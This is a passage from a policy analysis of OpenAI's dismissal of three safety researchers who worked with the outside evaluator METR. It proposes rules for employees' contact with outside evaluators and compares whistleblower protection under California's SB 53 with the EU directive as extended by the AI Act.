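OpenAI disputes that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo it shared with NPR stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. A company may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but because OpenAI has not published the specific violations, outsiders cannot compare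 the two accounts.

The letter argues that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that current employees are afraid to speak up. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the researchers feared OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI has since included METR among its first embedded assessors, so the first fear has not come true. The claim that current employees are afraid relies on the word of three former employees. OpenAI's board could test it with an anonymous survey of the safety teams, and the result would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals.

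### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

An employee who works with an outside evaluator may have to tell them what is missing from the evidence, because often only an insider can. That can conflict with the employee's duty to protect the company's secrets. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

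If the three researchers broke clear rules, their former colleagues still need to know what the rules were so that they can follow them. If the company applied the rules selectively, written rules would have made this harder. Under either account, a developer should agree on four things before an evaluator arrives:

1. What the contact person may share without asking, such as test methods, the number of runs and the existence of missing records.
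2. Who decides on everything else, and within how many hours.
3. Where both sides keep a record of what they exchanged.
4. Who outside the contact's own management reviews an alleged breach before the company dismisses anyone.

The last item is the least burdensome and probably matters the most. A review by the board's risk committee would delay a justified dismissal by only a few days, and the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime. The review would also let the company tell staff that someone other than the executives under investigation had seen the evidence.

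The Code's protection against retaliation does not clearly cover this situation. It applies to people who publish information about systemic risk or provide it to "competent authorities". METR is a private organisation, and a confidential conversation is not publication. An employee could therefore have more protection for giving a document to a regulator or a newspaper than for discussing it with the auditor the company had invited.

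### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

The Code's measure on risk culture leaves existing whistleblower law in force. For most of these companies, the relevant rules are California's SB 53 and the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act |
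|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
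| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem | The company's own channel, the authorities and, on certain conditions, the public |
| Internal channel | Large developers must accept anonymous reports, update the reporter monthly, and inform officers and directors quarterly | Companies with at least 50 workers must confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months |

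Both laws shift some of the burden of proof to the employer when an employee goes to court. Under SB 53, an employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Under the directive, if an employee reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did.

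SB 53 covers rather few people. A safety researcher qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer who notices agents on the internet might not, and independent contractors do not. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected another attack like the one on Hugging Face would struggle to show that it met this definition. The employee would be safer reporting that the company was breaking its published safety framework, because that violates SB 53 regardless of the damage. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government or a manager, but it does not cover reports of dangerous conduct that is lawful.

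The directive has the same weakness, since it protects only reports about breaches of law. An employee who thinks a company's risk threshold is reckless has no protection unless the threshold also infringes the AI Act, which is hard to judge while the Commission has decided so few cases. Most employees of the American developers work in the United States, and it is also uncertain whether a researcher in San Francisco who is dismissed after writing to the AI Office could rely on a European country's employment law.

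Neither the directive nor SB 53 protects someone merely for talking to an outside evaluator in private. The directive lets a company have a third party run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could solve part of the problem by appointing an outside body to assess models and receive reports. SB 53 would still not list that body as a recipient, so the developer would have to add the protection to its own contracts.

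The two employees in the Times story had a different problem, because their warning reached top executives and neither has publicly described any retaliation. Both laws require a company to keep people informed about what happens to a report made through its internal channel, but neither requires it to fix a danger that breaks no law.
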